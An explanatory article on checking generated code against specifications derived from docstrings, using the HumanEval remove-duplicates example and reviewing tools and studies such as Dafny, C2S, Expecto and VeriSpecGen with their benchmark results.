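# Checking generated code against specifications derived from its documentation

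## From a docstring to a check a machine can run

Programmers usually attach a short description in ordinary language to each function they write. In Python this is a *docstring*, placed directly under the function's first line. Java has similar comments called Javadoc, and "docstring" here covers both. A docstring helps people who read the code, but a computer cannot compare it with what the function does. A *specification* describes the same intended behavior in a form a computer can evaluate. Writing specifications by hand is slow and expensive, so programmers have mostly kept them for safety-critical software. A language model can now draft one from a docstring in seconds, and a machine can then check the code against it. The value of that check depends on how well the draft matches what the docstring's author meant.

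### Assertions, preconditions and postconditions

An *assertion* is a line of code that checks whether an expression is true, such as `assert total >= 0`. If the expression is false when the program reaches that line, the program stops with an error.

A *postcondition* is a condition that must hold after every successful run of a function. It relates the function's inputs and starting state to its output and final state. A *precondition* is a condition that the inputs must meet for the postcondition to be guaranteed. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 189 programming tasks with specifications, includes a function that removes the element at position k from an array. The precondition is that k is smaller than the array's size. The postcondition is that the result is one element shorter, the elements before position k are unchanged, and every later element has moved one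 place to the left. An array of five elements has positions 0 to 4, so a call with k = 5 fails the precondition and the postcondition is not guaranteed.

Without the precondition, a tester might try k = 5, see a crash and report a bug. That would be a *false alarm*, a failed check on code that does what its author intended. According to *Tratto* (2025), a paper on deriving such conditions automatically, preconditions reduce false alarms by ruling out invalid inputs, and postconditions expose failures.

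### One request, two meanings

Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2024) discuss a function from HumanEval, a widely used set of Python problems, in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* The first version of their paper, *Formalizing Natural Language Intent into Program Specifications via Large Language Models* (2023), includes the function's docstring, which begins "From a list of integers, remove all elements that occur more than once" and then gives the instruction to keep the remaining elements in order.

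Suppose the input is [1,2,3,2,4]. On one reading, the function removes both 2s and returns [1,3,4]. On another, it removes only the second 2 and returns [1,2,3,4]. The programmer wanted [1,3,4]. The wording arguably favors that result, but Endres and colleagues count it as ambiguous, and many people would expect [1,2,3,4].

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, returns to the example with a vaguer request, "remove duplicates", and shows the code that a language model typically writes for it:

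```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))
```

A Python dictionary keeps each key once, in insertion order, so this code returns [1,2,3,4]. The code runs without errors and looks right, but it is wrong for a user who wanted [1,3,4].

From the HumanEval docstring, GPT-4 produced these two postconditions, among others. The labels after the # signs are added here.

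```python
assert len(set(numbers)) == len(set(return_list))       # distinct-count
assert all(numbers.count(i) == 1 for i in return_list)  # occurs-once
```

The distinct-count assertion uses `set`, which discards repeats, to check that the input and output contain the same number of different values. The input [1,2,3,2,4] has four, so the assertion accepts [1,2,3,4] and rejects [1,3,4]. The occurs-once assertion requires each element of the output to occur exactly once in the input. It accepts [1,3,4] and rejects [1,2,3,4] because 2 occurs twice in the input. Each assertion fits one reading of the docstring, and a programmer who sees both can pick the intended one.

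Neither assertion pins its reading down, though. The occurs-once assertion accepts an empty list: there are no elements in it to break the rule. A function that returned an empty list for every input would pass. Lahiri's version closes this gap with another clause, which requires every element that occurs once in the input to turn up in the output:

```python
assert all(x in return_list for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1)
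```

The table works through several possible outputs for the input [1,2,3,2,4].

| Output | Distinct-count | Occurs-once | Occurs-once with Lahiri's clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,3,4] (intended) | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| [1,2,3,4] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [1,2,3,2,4] (unchanged) | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [7,8,9,10] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [] | rejects | accepts | rejects |
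| [4,3,1] | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| [1,1,3,4] | rejects | accepts | accepts |

Even with the extra clause, the specification accepts [4,3,1], which breaks the docstring's rule about order, and [1,1,3,4], which repeats an element. A programmer could exclude both by requiring the output to equal `[x for x in numbers if numbers.count(x) == 1]`. But that expression already implements the function, so the specification would duplicate the program.

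### Wrong specifications and weak ones

A specification is *correct* if it accepts every behaviour that the docstring's author intended, and *wrong* otherwise. It is *complete* if it rejects every behaviour that the author did not intend, and *too weak* otherwise.

For postconditions, the definitions translate directly into logic. Let I(x, y) mean that the author would accept output y for input x, and let D(x, y) mean that the derived postcondition accepts it. Then, for every permitted input x and every output y:

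- the postcondition is correct if I(x, y) implies D(x, y);
- the postcondition is complete if D(x, y) implies I(x, y).

If the intended result is [1,3,4], the occurs-once assertion is correct but too weak. The distinct-count assertion is wrong, because it rejects [1,3,4], and also too weak, because it accepts [7,8,9,10]. A function that returns its input unchanged satisfies it on every list. So a specification can raise false alarms and miss real faults at the same time. In the extreme cases, `true` is a correct postcondition for any docstring, as Endres and colleagues point out, but catches nothing, while `false` is complete for any docstring but rejects every program.

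The directions are reversed for preconditions. In the array example, the correct precondition is k < size, and Ye and colleagues consider two mistaken versions. The stricter one, k < size − 1, excludes the last position, so the specification is too weak and a program that mishandles the last element still passes. The looser one, k < size + 1, requires a proper result for a position that does not exist. This makes the specification wrong, because programs the author would have accepted fail.

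The papers use "sound" and "complete" in opposite senses. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it does not reject valid behaviour, whereas Ye and colleagues call it sound if it admits only correct programs. Lee and Heo (2026), in *Expecto*, which describes a system for deriving specifications from problem descriptions, follow Ye and colleagues but require only that a sound specification reject more than a set share of incorrect outputs (half, in their main experiments).

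| Term used here | Endres and colleagues | Lahiri | Ye and colleagues; Lee and Heo |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | sound | complete |
| complete | complete | complete | sound |

Both usages make sense, since Lahiri wants every rejection to be justified and Ye and colleagues want every acceptance to be. But a "soundness" score in one paper may measure what another calls "completeness", so all results here use the terms in the left-hand column.

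### Tests, run-time checks and proofs

Lahiri distinguishes three ways of checking code against a specification. The one that takes the least effort is to run the function on chosen test inputs and evaluate the postcondition each time. The outcome depends heavily on which inputs are chosen. The `dict.fromkeys` code fails the occurs-once assertion on [1,2,3,2,4] but passes it on [5,6,7], where the two readings of "remove duplicates" give the same result because there are no repeats.

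A programmer can also leave the assertion in the finished program, which then evaluates it on every run. This catches faults on inputs that nobody thought to test, but only once such an input arrives. It also slows the program. The occurs-once assertion scans the whole input again for each element of the output, so on a long list the check takes far longer than the function.

The third way is to prove, without running the code, that it meets its specification on all permitted inputs. A program that attempts this is called a *verifier*. Loops make the proof difficult because they may repeat any number of times, so the verifier cannot follow each repetition separately. It needs a *loop invariant*, which course notes from the University of Maryland define as a condition that is true before the loop starts, is true after each pass, and helps to prove that the loop works.

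Suppose a programmer writes the [1,3,4] version as a loop that goes through the input and copies each element that occurs only once. A suitable invariant is that after i passes, the output holds exactly those of the first i elements that occur once in the whole input, in their original order. Before the loop starts, i is 0 and the output is empty, so the invariant holds. Each pass copies the next element if it occurs once in the input and skips it otherwise, so the invariant still holds. After the last pass, i equals the length of the list, so the invariant implies the postcondition.

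Several languages and tools for writing or checking specifications recur in the research:

- Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Programmers write preconditions after the keyword `requires` and postconditions after `ensures`.
- Verus is a verifier of the same general kind for programs in the language Rust.
- Lean is a programming language and proof assistant: a person or a model writes out a proof, and Lean checks it.
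- Rocq, formerly called Coq, is an older proof assistant.
- JML, the Java Modeling Language, is a notation for putting preconditions and postconditions into the comments of Java programs, where other tools can check them.
- icontract is a Python library that attaches preconditions and postconditions to a function and evaluates them when the function runs.

Dafny and Verus leave most of the proving to an automatic solver and need only hints, such as loop invariants, from the programmer. Ye and colleagues see this automation as both a help and a drawback, because the solver works as a black box and a failed proof can be hard to debug. Lean proofs contain explicit intermediate steps that a model can inspect and repair, but a person or a program has to write those steps.

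### What a failed check may mean

The `dict.fromkeys` code fails the occurs-once assertion on [1,2,3,2,4]. This establishes that the code and the assertion disagree, and there are several possible explanations.

- The code is faulty. The user wanted [1,3,4] and got [1,2,3,4].
- The specification is wrong. The user wanted [1,2,3,4], the code delivers it, and the assertion encodes a reading that the user never had in mind. The failure is a false alarm.
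- The docstring is ambiguous. The code follows one reading and the assertion the other, and only the author can settle which was meant.
- The docstring is false. Perhaps a maintainer changed the function to keep one copy of each number and forgot to update the text. The assertion then matches the docstring and the code matches what the maintainer wants.

The last case is a practical concern because, as Endres and colleagues note, there is typically no guarantee that code and documentation agree. Researchers have the same problem with their own oracles, the references they check code against. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) describes oracles as "instruments rather than ground truth", and two of its findings concern its own oracles.

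A proof can also fail because of the verifier's limitations. AdaCore's *How to Investigate Unproved Checks*, part of the manual for the GNATprove verifier, lists six reasons for an unproved check. Two are real errors, in the code or in the assertion. The other four are missing annotations, gaps in the tool's model of the language, a time limit, and a prover that is "not smart enough". Automatic provers have particular trouble with multiplication and division, floating-point numbers, and properties that need mathematical induction, such as the sum of an array's elements.

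Sometimes the missing annotation belongs to a different function, and a proof fails because that function's specification is too weak. Dafny's introductory guide has a function `Abs` that computes absolute values, with the single postcondition that the result is not negative. Dafny fails to prove that `Abs(3)` equals 3, although the code does return 3. When Dafny verifies code that calls `Abs`, it uses only the postcondition of `Abs` and ignores the body.

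### What a passed check leaves open

The guide uses the same function to show the opposite problem. If a programmer replaces the body of `Abs` with a line that always returns 0, the proof still succeeds, because 0 is not negative. A proof covers untested inputs, but only those that the precondition permits, and it establishes only the stated properties. According to the guide, programmers who use Dafny have to write bug-free annotations instead of bug-free code.

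Some gaps are hard to spot by reading. In Python, a function could empty the caller's list and return that same list. `numbers` would then be empty when the assertions run, and every assertion in the remove-duplicates example would pass. This is why the definition of a postcondition includes the starting state. JML and icontract both let a postcondition refer to a value as it was before the call.

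A proof can also succeed because the specification contradicts itself. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (2025) gives a Dafny search function with a faulty postcondition, which no return value can satisfy when the two ends of the search range are adjacent. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Dafny proves a plainly false assertion in the code that calls the function, and by default it reports no problem.

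The code and the specification can also share a misreading. The `dict.fromkeys` code satisfies the distinct-count assertion on every possible list, and a verifier could in principle prove it. A user who wanted [1,3,4] would then have a valid proof that the wrong code meets the wrong specification, and the program they wanted would fail the assertion.

### When a model writes the code

That last case matters more as models write more of the code. Lahiri calls the gap between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap", and argues that AI widens it because models produce code faster than people can review it and because the code looks plausible even where it is wrong. Some developers now describe what they want and accept the result with little or no review. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, add that non-experts rely on generated code they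 cannot reliably validate.

Lahiri proposes working on what he calls intent formalization, the automatic translation of informal intent into checkable specifications. A project could start with a few tests aimed at likely misunderstandings and go on to full specifications and proofs where reliability matters enough to justify them. He thinks the time is right because verification tools have matured over decades and the models that write code can also draft specifications. He argues that once human review disappears, formal specifications become the only scalable way to check code against intent.

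Only the user can say whether a specification is correct, and Lahiri calls this the central bottleneck. A docstring written by a person is at least separate evidence of what that person wanted. If one model writes the function, its docstring and the specification, all three may contain the same misreading, and few people will read any of them. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) notes that source code describes precisely what a system does, which may not be what anyone intended. It therefore treats human authors as arguably the best source of documentation, and doubts that relying on purely formal specifications would even be desirable while the true intention is uncertain.

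One response is to check the docstring, specification and code against one another for disagreements, but this misses any misreading that all three share. Lahiri prefers to ask the user a few concrete questions about inputs on which candidate programs give different outputs. For "remove duplicates", [1,2,3,2,4] is such an input, but [5,6,7] is not, because it has no duplicates.

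## How specifications are derived from documentation

Programs that turn documentation into checkable conditions existed before language models. The early ones used grammatical rules and hand-written patterns, so they could translate only certain kinds of sentences. A language model can process any wording but may translate it wrongly, and much recent work focuses on catching those errors while the specification is being written.

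### Translators before language models

Pandita, Xiao and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring Method Specifications from Natural Language API Descriptions*, built a translator for the documentation of software libraries. One of their examples comes from a C# library for Facebook, where a function takes a property name. According to its documentation, the name has to be a valid identifier of at most 32 characters, start with a letter from a to z, and consist only of small letters, digits and underscores. All of this stands in one long sentence, which the translator handles in four steps:

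1. It labels every word as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. An ordinary English parser takes "null" and "false" for adjectives, so the translator has a list of programming words that it always treats as nouns.
2. It compares the labeled sentence with a set of templates. The simplest fits a subject, a verb and an object, as in "path cannot be null". Others fit a condition with its result, a phrase that begins with a preposition, or a noun with a "which" clause.
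3. It turns the match into a logical formula and sorts the verb into one of seven classes, such as "greater", "begin" and "consist". "Starting with" and "begins with" therefore lead to the same formula.
4. It replaces each class with code. For a string, "greater" becomes a comparison of the string's length with a number.

The property name gets three preconditions this way, for its length, its first character and its permitted characters. The last is faulty as printed because its pattern, `([a-z][0-9][_])*`, matches only a repeated sequence of a letter, a digit and an underscore, in that order, so it rejects an ordinary name like `color`.

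To measure accuracy, the researchers picked out by hand 1,691 sentences that stated a precondition or a postcondition. The translator produced the right formula for 1,410 of them, or 83%. Accuracy for individual classes of the two libraries ranged from 67% to 93%. The translator failed to translate a remark that two arrays "must be of equal size", which appears 20 times in the documentation of one class, and this lowered the accuracy for that class from 82.5% to 66.7%.

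The translator also processed each sentence separately. Pandita and colleagues give the example of a parameter that holds pairs of ids and values. The first sentence introduces the pairs, the next limits each id to the range 0 to 200, and a third limits each value to 128 characters. The translator could not link these limits to the parameter, though a human reader easily would. Fragments were also a problem. "True if path is an absolute path; otherwise false" has no main subject or verb, and the translator could complete it only because it appeared under the heading for return values.

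Several groups wrote similar translators for Java. *C2S*, a 2020 paper by Zhai, Shi and colleagues, compares a tool of the same name with three earlier tools on 511 functions. In the table, precision is the share of a tool's specifications that were right, and recall is the share of the expected specifications that it produced. The figures for the earlier tools also come from C2S's developers.

| Tool | What it translates | A comment it cannot translate | Precision | Recall |
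|---|---|---|---|---|
| @tComment | statements about null values | "Throws NoSuchElementException if this deque is empty" | 91% | 26% |
| Toradocu | conditions for exceptions, such as "is negative" or "is null" | the same comment | 58% | 41% |
| Jdoctor | preconditions, exceptions and some return values | "Returns the first element in this list" | 85% | 76% |
| C2S | all of these, and changes to an object | "Returns the n'th item down (zero-relative) from the top of this stack" | 96% | 91% |

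@tComment, Toradocu and Jdoctor can fail on ordinary comments because they rely on patterns that their developers wrote by hand. If a comment fits no pattern, they produce no specification for it. Jdoctor also can't describe a function that returns no value, so it produces no specification for `clear()`, whose comment is "Removes all of the elements from this set".

C2S derives specifications from word associations rather than hand-written sentence patterns. Its developers collected 3,547 pairs of comments and JML specifications from Java's standard library and recorded which pieces of specification tend to accompany which words. "Empty", for example, goes with `isEmpty`, `size` and `0`. Given a new comment, C2S gathers the pieces associated with its words, assembles them into every condition that the grammar and the function's types allow, and runs the project's existing tests to filter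 out incorrect conditions. For a function that removes and returns "the first element from this list", C2S generates one condition in which the result equals the list's first element after the call, and another in which it equals the first element before the call. The tests rule out the "after" condition because the function has removed that element by then.

C2S still treats a comment as a bag of words, ignoring their order. For a function that adds an edge between two points of a graph, it produced the condition that the graph contains the starting point but omitted the edge. Its specification language also has no whole numbers other than −1, 0 and 1, so it could not have expressed Facebook's 32-character limit. Zhai and colleagues chose search over machine learning because so few written specifications existed to learn from. Large language models can work despite that shortage because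 they can often do tasks that hardly appear in their training data.

### Prompting a model directly

In the simplest method, a developer gives a model the docstring and asks for a postcondition. Endres and colleagues used this method in the study that produced the remove-duplicates assertions. They gave the models the docstring and the function's first line, which includes its parameter names and types, and asked for an assertion in the function's programming language. They had to experiment with the wording because, without certain instructions, the models tended to return a test for one particular input or a block of code with side effects that could alter the data under test.

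The prompts varied in two ways. The "base" prompt asks for a postcondition that covers everything the function should do, and the "simple" prompt asks for one that covers a single aspect. Each comes in versions with and without the function's code, making four prompts in all. Each model generated ten postconditions per prompt for each Python problem.

The simple prompt was added because models asked to specify everything a function does often tried to rewrite the whole function as an assertion and got it wrong. One HumanEval problem asks for a function that replaces each space in a text with an underscore, except that a run of more than two spaces becomes a single hyphen. With the base prompt, GPT-4 wrote a long assertion that, among other things, forbids two underscores in a row. A run of exactly two spaces should become two underscores, so the assertion rejects a correct result. With the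 simple prompt, GPT-4 wrote an assertion that checks only that the result contains no spaces. This assertion is correct, but a function that always returns an empty text would pass it.

Asking for a more complete specification thus raises the chance that it is wrong but lowers the chance that it is weak. A developer who wants few false alarms would choose the simple prompt, while one who wants to catch more faults would choose the base prompt and accept more rejections of good code.

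### When the specification comes from the code

Endres and colleagues left the code out of the prompt by default because they envisioned a workflow in which the user approves a few postconditions before the model writes code to satisfy them. When code does exist, including it in the prompt has a drawback, because the model may interpret an ambiguous docstring to match the code. For example, a model shown the `dict.fromkeys` function may well write the distinct-count assertion, which that function always passes.

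An older tool, Daikon, infers specifications only from a program's runs. It runs the program many times and keeps the conditions that held every time. As Endres and colleagues point out, such conditions always agree with the implementation on those runs. If the program returned a wrong answer each time, Daikon would record that answer as a rule. In *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept this kind of inference where people already trust the code. They argue that the specification for code a model has just written should come from the natural-language description, because the code may contain the faults that the check is meant to find.

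The code can also influence a specification indirectly. C2S builds its candidates from the comment alone but discards any candidate that the existing code violates during the project's tests. If a test triggers a bug in the code, C2S may discard the candidate that would have exposed it. The human judges in that study also set aside cases where comment and code disagreed, then compared each remaining specification with the source code. The 96% precision therefore measures agreement with working code and does not estimate how well C2S would perform on faulty code.

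Hiding everything except the docstring is not practical for larger programs. Endres and colleagues found that, for functions from real Java projects, models rarely wrote meaningful postconditions that compiled unless the prompt included other parts of the file. The researchers therefore added related functions and type information until the prompt was full. A prompt can include this context and still leave out the body of the function under test, as half of their Java prompts did. On the short Python problems, showing the code made no significant difference to correctness, but that code was a correct reference solution, so the models had no faults to copy.

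### Building a specification from the outline down

Lee and Heo argue against asking a model for a whole specification at once, because a complicated problem contains more conditions than the model can reliably handle together, and a small mistake in one condition can make an otherwise correct specification wrong. Their system, Expecto, has the model write an outline first and fill in the parts later, and it checks the unfinished specification at every step.

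The main example is a programming-contest problem. A field has n rows and m columns, and some cells contain walls. A bomb at row x and column y destroys every wall in that row and column. The program must report whether one bomb can destroy all the walls and, if so, where to put it. The problem statement includes an example in which the field is a single cell containing a wall and the correct output is (True, 1, 1).

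Expecto keeps a list of *predicates* (conditions that are true or false for given values) that have a description in prose but no formal definition. At the start, the list contains only `Spec`, whose description is the whole problem statement. The model defines it with the help of two further predicates. Slightly simplified, the definition is:

```
Spec:  if possible:
           ValidPos(x, y) and WipesAll(x, y)
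       else:
           for every r, c:  ValidPos(r, c) implies not WipesAll(r, c)
```

The model describes `ValidPos` and `WipesAll` in a sentence each, and Expecto adds both to its list of undefined predicates. It then picks one and asks the model to define it, supplying the original problem statement and everything defined so far. The model defines `WipesAll` to mean that every wall lies in the bomb's row or column, which requires another predicate, `IsWall`. Expecto repeats the procedure until the list is empty.

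Counting from zero or from one is an easy thing to get wrong here. Programming languages usually number the rows of a table from 0, but the example output puts the bomb at (1, 1), so this problem numbers them from 1. Suppose the model overlooks this and defines `ValidPos(x, y)` as 0 ≤ x < n and 0 ≤ y < m. Expecto inserts the values from the example into `Spec`. Since n, m, x and y are all 1 and `possible` is true, the formula becomes:

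(0 ≤ 1 < 1) and (0 ≤ 1 < 1) and WipesAll(1, 1)

Expecto passes this to an *SMT solver*, a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true. `WipesAll` has no definition yet, so the solver may treat it as either true or false. Neither choice makes the formula true, because 1 < 1 is false, so the definition of `ValidPos` must be wrong. Expecto can detect this before `WipesAll` has a definition. It sends the failed example back to the model, which gets up to three attempts at a repair. With the right definition, 1 ≤ x ≤ n and 1 ≤ y ≤ m, the solver can satisfy the formula by treating `WipesAll` as true, and Expecto continues.

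A single example leaves other mistakes undetected. If the model had mixed up rows and columns and written 1 ≤ x ≤ m and 1 ≤ y ≤ n, the formula would still hold, since n and m are both 1. The example also has `possible` set to true, so it never tests the "else" part. In general, examples of correct output can reveal that a specification is wrong, but not that it is too weak. Expecto can also use incorrect examples, but users seldom have any. Without examples, it checks only that the specification is neither contradictory nor true of everything.

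To avoid depending on a single attempt, Expecto asks the model for three alternative definitions at each step and keeps the ones that pass the checks. It continues with the partial specification that has the fewest predicates left to define, and goes back to another if it can't complete that one.

Direct prompting did badly on the bomb problem. The base prompt produced a long assertion with two errors. The simple prompt produced this:

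```python
assert (not possible) or (1 <= y <= n and 1 <= x <= m)
```

Lee and Heo call this specification too weak, and a program that answered "impossible" for every field would indeed pass. The specification also mixes up rows and columns, so it rejects a bomb in row 3 of a field with three rows and one column.

### What Expecto's results show

Lee and Heo compared Expecto, running on GPT-4.1-mini, with the base and simple prompts. They used the 164 problems of HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, and 127 harder contest problems from the APPS collection. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted all the known correct outputs, and as strong enough if it rejected more than half of a set of incorrect ones.

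| Specifications | HumanEval+: Expecto | Base | Simple | APPS: Expecto | Base | Simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and strong enough | 103 | 86 | 83 | 59 | 24 | 21 |
| Correct but too weak | 42 | 14 | 53 | 51 | 17 | 62 |
| Wrong but strong enough | 15 | 17 | 16 | 11 | 61 | 26 |
| Neither | 4 | 47 | 12 | 6 | 25 | 18 |

On APPS, the base prompt mostly produced specifications that rejected correct outputs, and the simple prompt mostly produced weak ones. For a problem about whether two squares intersect, direct prompting produced a specification that only required the answer to be "YES" or "NO". Expecto's failures were also mostly weak specifications, because it starts from a specification that accepts everything, adds conditions step by step, and tests them only against correct outputs. A developer using it would see relatively few false alarms but would miss faults on at least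 about a quarter of the easy problems and two fifths of the hard ones.

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Lee and Heo compared the full system with one without the search and one without either the search or the division into predicates. All three versions used the same checks.

| Version | Successes, HumanEval+ | Successes, APPS | Model calls per problem (HumanEval+, APPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
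| Whole specification at once | 75 | 26 | 2.6, 3.5 |
| Division into predicates | 86 | 43 | 4.3, 5.7 |
| Division and search | 103 | 59 | 19.1, 27.3 |

Dividing the problem reduced the number of specifications that were neither correct nor strong enough from 55 to 3 on HumanEval+ and from 88 to 5 on APPS. The search added about as many further successes as dividing the problem had, but needed more than four times as many calls.

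The checks also made a large difference. With division and search but only a check of syntax and types, Expecto succeeded on 85 HumanEval+ problems and 35 APPS problems. Adding a logic check for contradictory and trivial specifications raised these counts to 93 and 40, and adding three correct input-output pairs per problem raised them to 103 and 59. Without the added checks, Expecto did no better than the base prompt on HumanEval+, with 85 successes against 86, so its lead on easy problems depends on these checks, which direct prompting did not have. On APPS, it led by 35 to 24 even without them.

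The standard for a "strong enough" specification was low, since one could accept 49% of the wrong outputs it was tested on and still count as a success. HumanEval+ and APPS include only correct outputs, so Lee and Heo made incorrect ones by shuffling, giving each input five outputs that belonged to other inputs. They did not require a specification to reject all of these because a few may be right by accident, for instance where a problem has several valid answers. Shuffled outputs are also easier to reject than those of a program with a subtle bug, which are often nearly right. Expecto's count stayed relatively stable when Lee and Heo tried other thresholds, even when they required a specification to reject every shuffled output. They left out test cases on which the solver ran out of time, which can only have helped Expecto.

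### Tracing each requirement to a test

Expecto divides a specification according to its logical structure. VeriSpecGen, the system that Ye and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper, divides the description itself. It has a model break the prose into *atomic requirements*, each of which states one property that a test can check. For a function that finds the most frequent element of a list, there are three:

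- the list is not empty;
- no element occurs more often than the result;
- if several elements are equally frequent, a tie-breaking rule decides.

The model then writes three kinds of tests for each requirement: correct outputs that the specification must accept, incorrect outputs that it must reject, and invalid inputs that the precondition must exclude. VeriSpecGen records which requirement each test belongs to. After writing the tests, the model writes a specification in Lean, with a separate clause for each requirement where possible.

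Suppose the first draft leaves out the tie-breaking rule. In the list [1,2] both numbers occur once, and the rule makes 1 the right answer, so one of the tests gives 2 as an incorrect output. The draft accepts 2. Because the test belongs to the tie-breaking requirement, VeriSpecGen can identify that requirement as the one the model needs to repair, and the model changes only that clause. Once all the tests pass, the model tries to generate new ones that break the specification. If it succeeds, another round of repairs begins.

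To check a specification against a test, VeriSpecGen inserts the test's values into the specification and has Lean try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. If Lean can do neither, a language model decides whether the specification passes that test. Unlike Expecto's three examples, VeriSpecGen's tests include incorrect outputs, which can reveal a weak specification as well as a wrong one.

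VeriSpecGen gets the correct output for each test by running a program. If nobody supplies a trusted program, a language model writes one, as it always did in the experiments on VERINA. Ye and colleagues stress that VeriSpecGen uses the program only to label test outputs and never reads its code. But if the model misreads the documentation, those outputs can still be wrong. For example, if the generated program wrongly keeps one copy of each duplicate, the tests will list [1,2,3,4] as the correct result for [1,2,3,2,4], and VeriSpecGen will change any specification that disagrees, even a correct one.

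The results on VERINA are the percentage of specifications that passed the benchmark's own tests, which were not available to VeriSpecGen. In direct generation, the same model makes a single attempt with two worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Direct generation | VeriSpecGen |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.0% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 36.7% | 68.5% |
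| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 29.3% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.8% | 23.0% |

Part of the gain comes from having more attempts. Opus 4.5 reached 72.2% when it judged and revised its own specifications for up to 25 rounds without any tests. It reached 73.8% with tests but no division into requirements, and 81.0% with everything except the final attempts to break the specification. For the weaker Qwen3-Coder-30B, the simpler kinds of revision lowered the score from 29.3% to 27.0% when it judged its own specifications, and to 20.9% when it had tests that it could not trace to requirements. The full method raised the score from 29.3% to 50.3%. A failed test apparently helps a weak model only if the model is also told which part of the specification to change.

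Ye and colleagues also used the method to produce training data. They ran it with Sonnet 4.5 on 11,981 contest problems and obtained a specification that passed its tests for 6,842 of them, or 57%. Training Qwen3-Coder-30B on the finished specifications alone raised its score for direct generation only slightly, from 29.4% to 30.4%. Training it on the intermediate steps as well, including the requirements and the repairs, raised the score to 47.6%.

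### Specifications in coding tools

Some coding tools, such as GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon Web Services' Kiro, already center their workflows on specifications, encouraging developers to describe systematically what they want before a model writes the code. These specifications are written in ordinary language. According to Lee and Heo, such systems only include them as formatted text in the prompt for the model that generates the code. A careful specification of this kind may well lead to better code, but it can be as ambiguous as a docstring, and a verifier cannot check code against it. Lee and Heo submitted their paper in November 2025, and both products may have added checkable specifications since.

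## Assertions measured with tests and seeded faults

To count how often models write wrong or weak specifications, researchers need to know what each function's author intended, but with hundreds of functions they cannot ask every author. Most use a trusted program and its tests as a stand-in for that intent. A derived specification should accept the trusted program's behavior and reject the behavior of faulty versions.

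### Two scores and a worked example

Endres and colleagues turned this idea into two measures. Each problem in their study has a docstring, a trusted program r (the *reference code*) and a set T of test inputs. A postcondition is *test-set-correct* if the reference code never violates it on the tests:

post(i, r(i)) is true for every i in T

The second measure needs *mutants*, which are faulty versions of the program. Every mutant must differ from the reference code on at least one test, and no two mutants may behave alike on all of them. The *completeness score* of a correct postcondition is the share of mutants that it rejects:

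score = (number of mutants m for which post(i, m(i)) is false for some i in T) / (number of mutants)

Take the remove-duplicates function again, and suppose that the tests are [1,2,3,2,4] and [5,6,7]. The reference code returns [1,3,4] and [5,6,7]. Here are five invented mutants, with the verdicts of the occurs-once assertion on its own and with Lahiri's extra clause:

| Mutant | Outputs | Occurs-once | With Lahiri's clause |
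|---|---|---|---|
| keeps one copy of each number | [1,2,3,4], [5,6,7] | rejects | rejects |
| returns the input unchanged | [1,2,3,2,4], [5,6,7] | rejects | rejects |
| always returns an empty list | [], [] | accepts | rejects |
| drops the last element of the right result | [1,3], [5,6] | accepts | rejects |
| reverses the right result | [4,3,1], [7,6,5] | accepts | accepts |
| **Completeness score** | | 2/5 = 0.4 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

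Both versions accept the reference code's outputs, so both are test-set-correct. The distinct-count assertion rejects [1,3,4], so it is wrong and gets no completeness score.

Removing the test [1,2,3,2,4] leaves only [5,6,7]. The first two mutants behave like the reference code on that test, so they no longer count as mutants. The distinct-count assertion is wrong, but it accepts the reference code's only remaining output, which makes it test-set-correct. It also rejects two of the three remaining mutants, so it scores 0.67. The correct assertion, occurs-once, scores 0 because it rejects none of them.

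A model may also give a different answer each time, so Endres and colleagues collect several postconditions per problem. If a model writes n of them and c are correct, *accept@k* is the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one correct postcondition:

accept@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With ten postconditions, four of them correct, accept@1 is 0.4 and accept@5 is 1 − 6/252, or about 0.98. The higher number is useful only to someone who can pick out a correct postcondition from the five. For a check that runs without human review, accept@1 is the relevant figure.

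### GPT-4 on short Python problems

Endres and colleagues ran their study in 2023 and 2024 on the 164 problems of HumanEval+, which they call EvalPlus. Each problem has about 775 tests. To create mutants, they had GPT-3.5 try to solve each problem 200 times and kept the attempts that failed a test, which they called "natural" mutants. They then asked for 200 more solutions with a deliberate error. After they removed duplicates, the problems had between 4 and 233 mutants each, with a median of 55.

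GPT-4 was the strongest of the three models tested. In the table, "partial" requests used the "simple" prompt and "full" requests used the "base" prompt.

| Request | Shown to GPT-4 | Correct (accept@1) | Mean completeness score | Postconditions that reject every mutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | docstring | 77% | 0.52 | 9% |
| Partial | docstring and code | 76% | 0.56 | 9% |
| Full | docstring | 63% | 0.85 | 35% |
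| Full | docstring and code | 71% | 0.82 | 35% |

The models are now outdated, but Lee and Heo saw the same trade-off with GPT-4.1-mini, where full requests give stronger postconditions but also more wrong ones. Multiplying the two scores, which treats wrong postconditions as useless, gives a rough measure of the balance. By this measure, one full request to GPT-4 with the docstring alone catches about 0.63 × 0.85 = 54% of mutants, and one partial request catches about 40%. However, 37% of the full postconditions reject correct code, compared with 23% of the partial ones.

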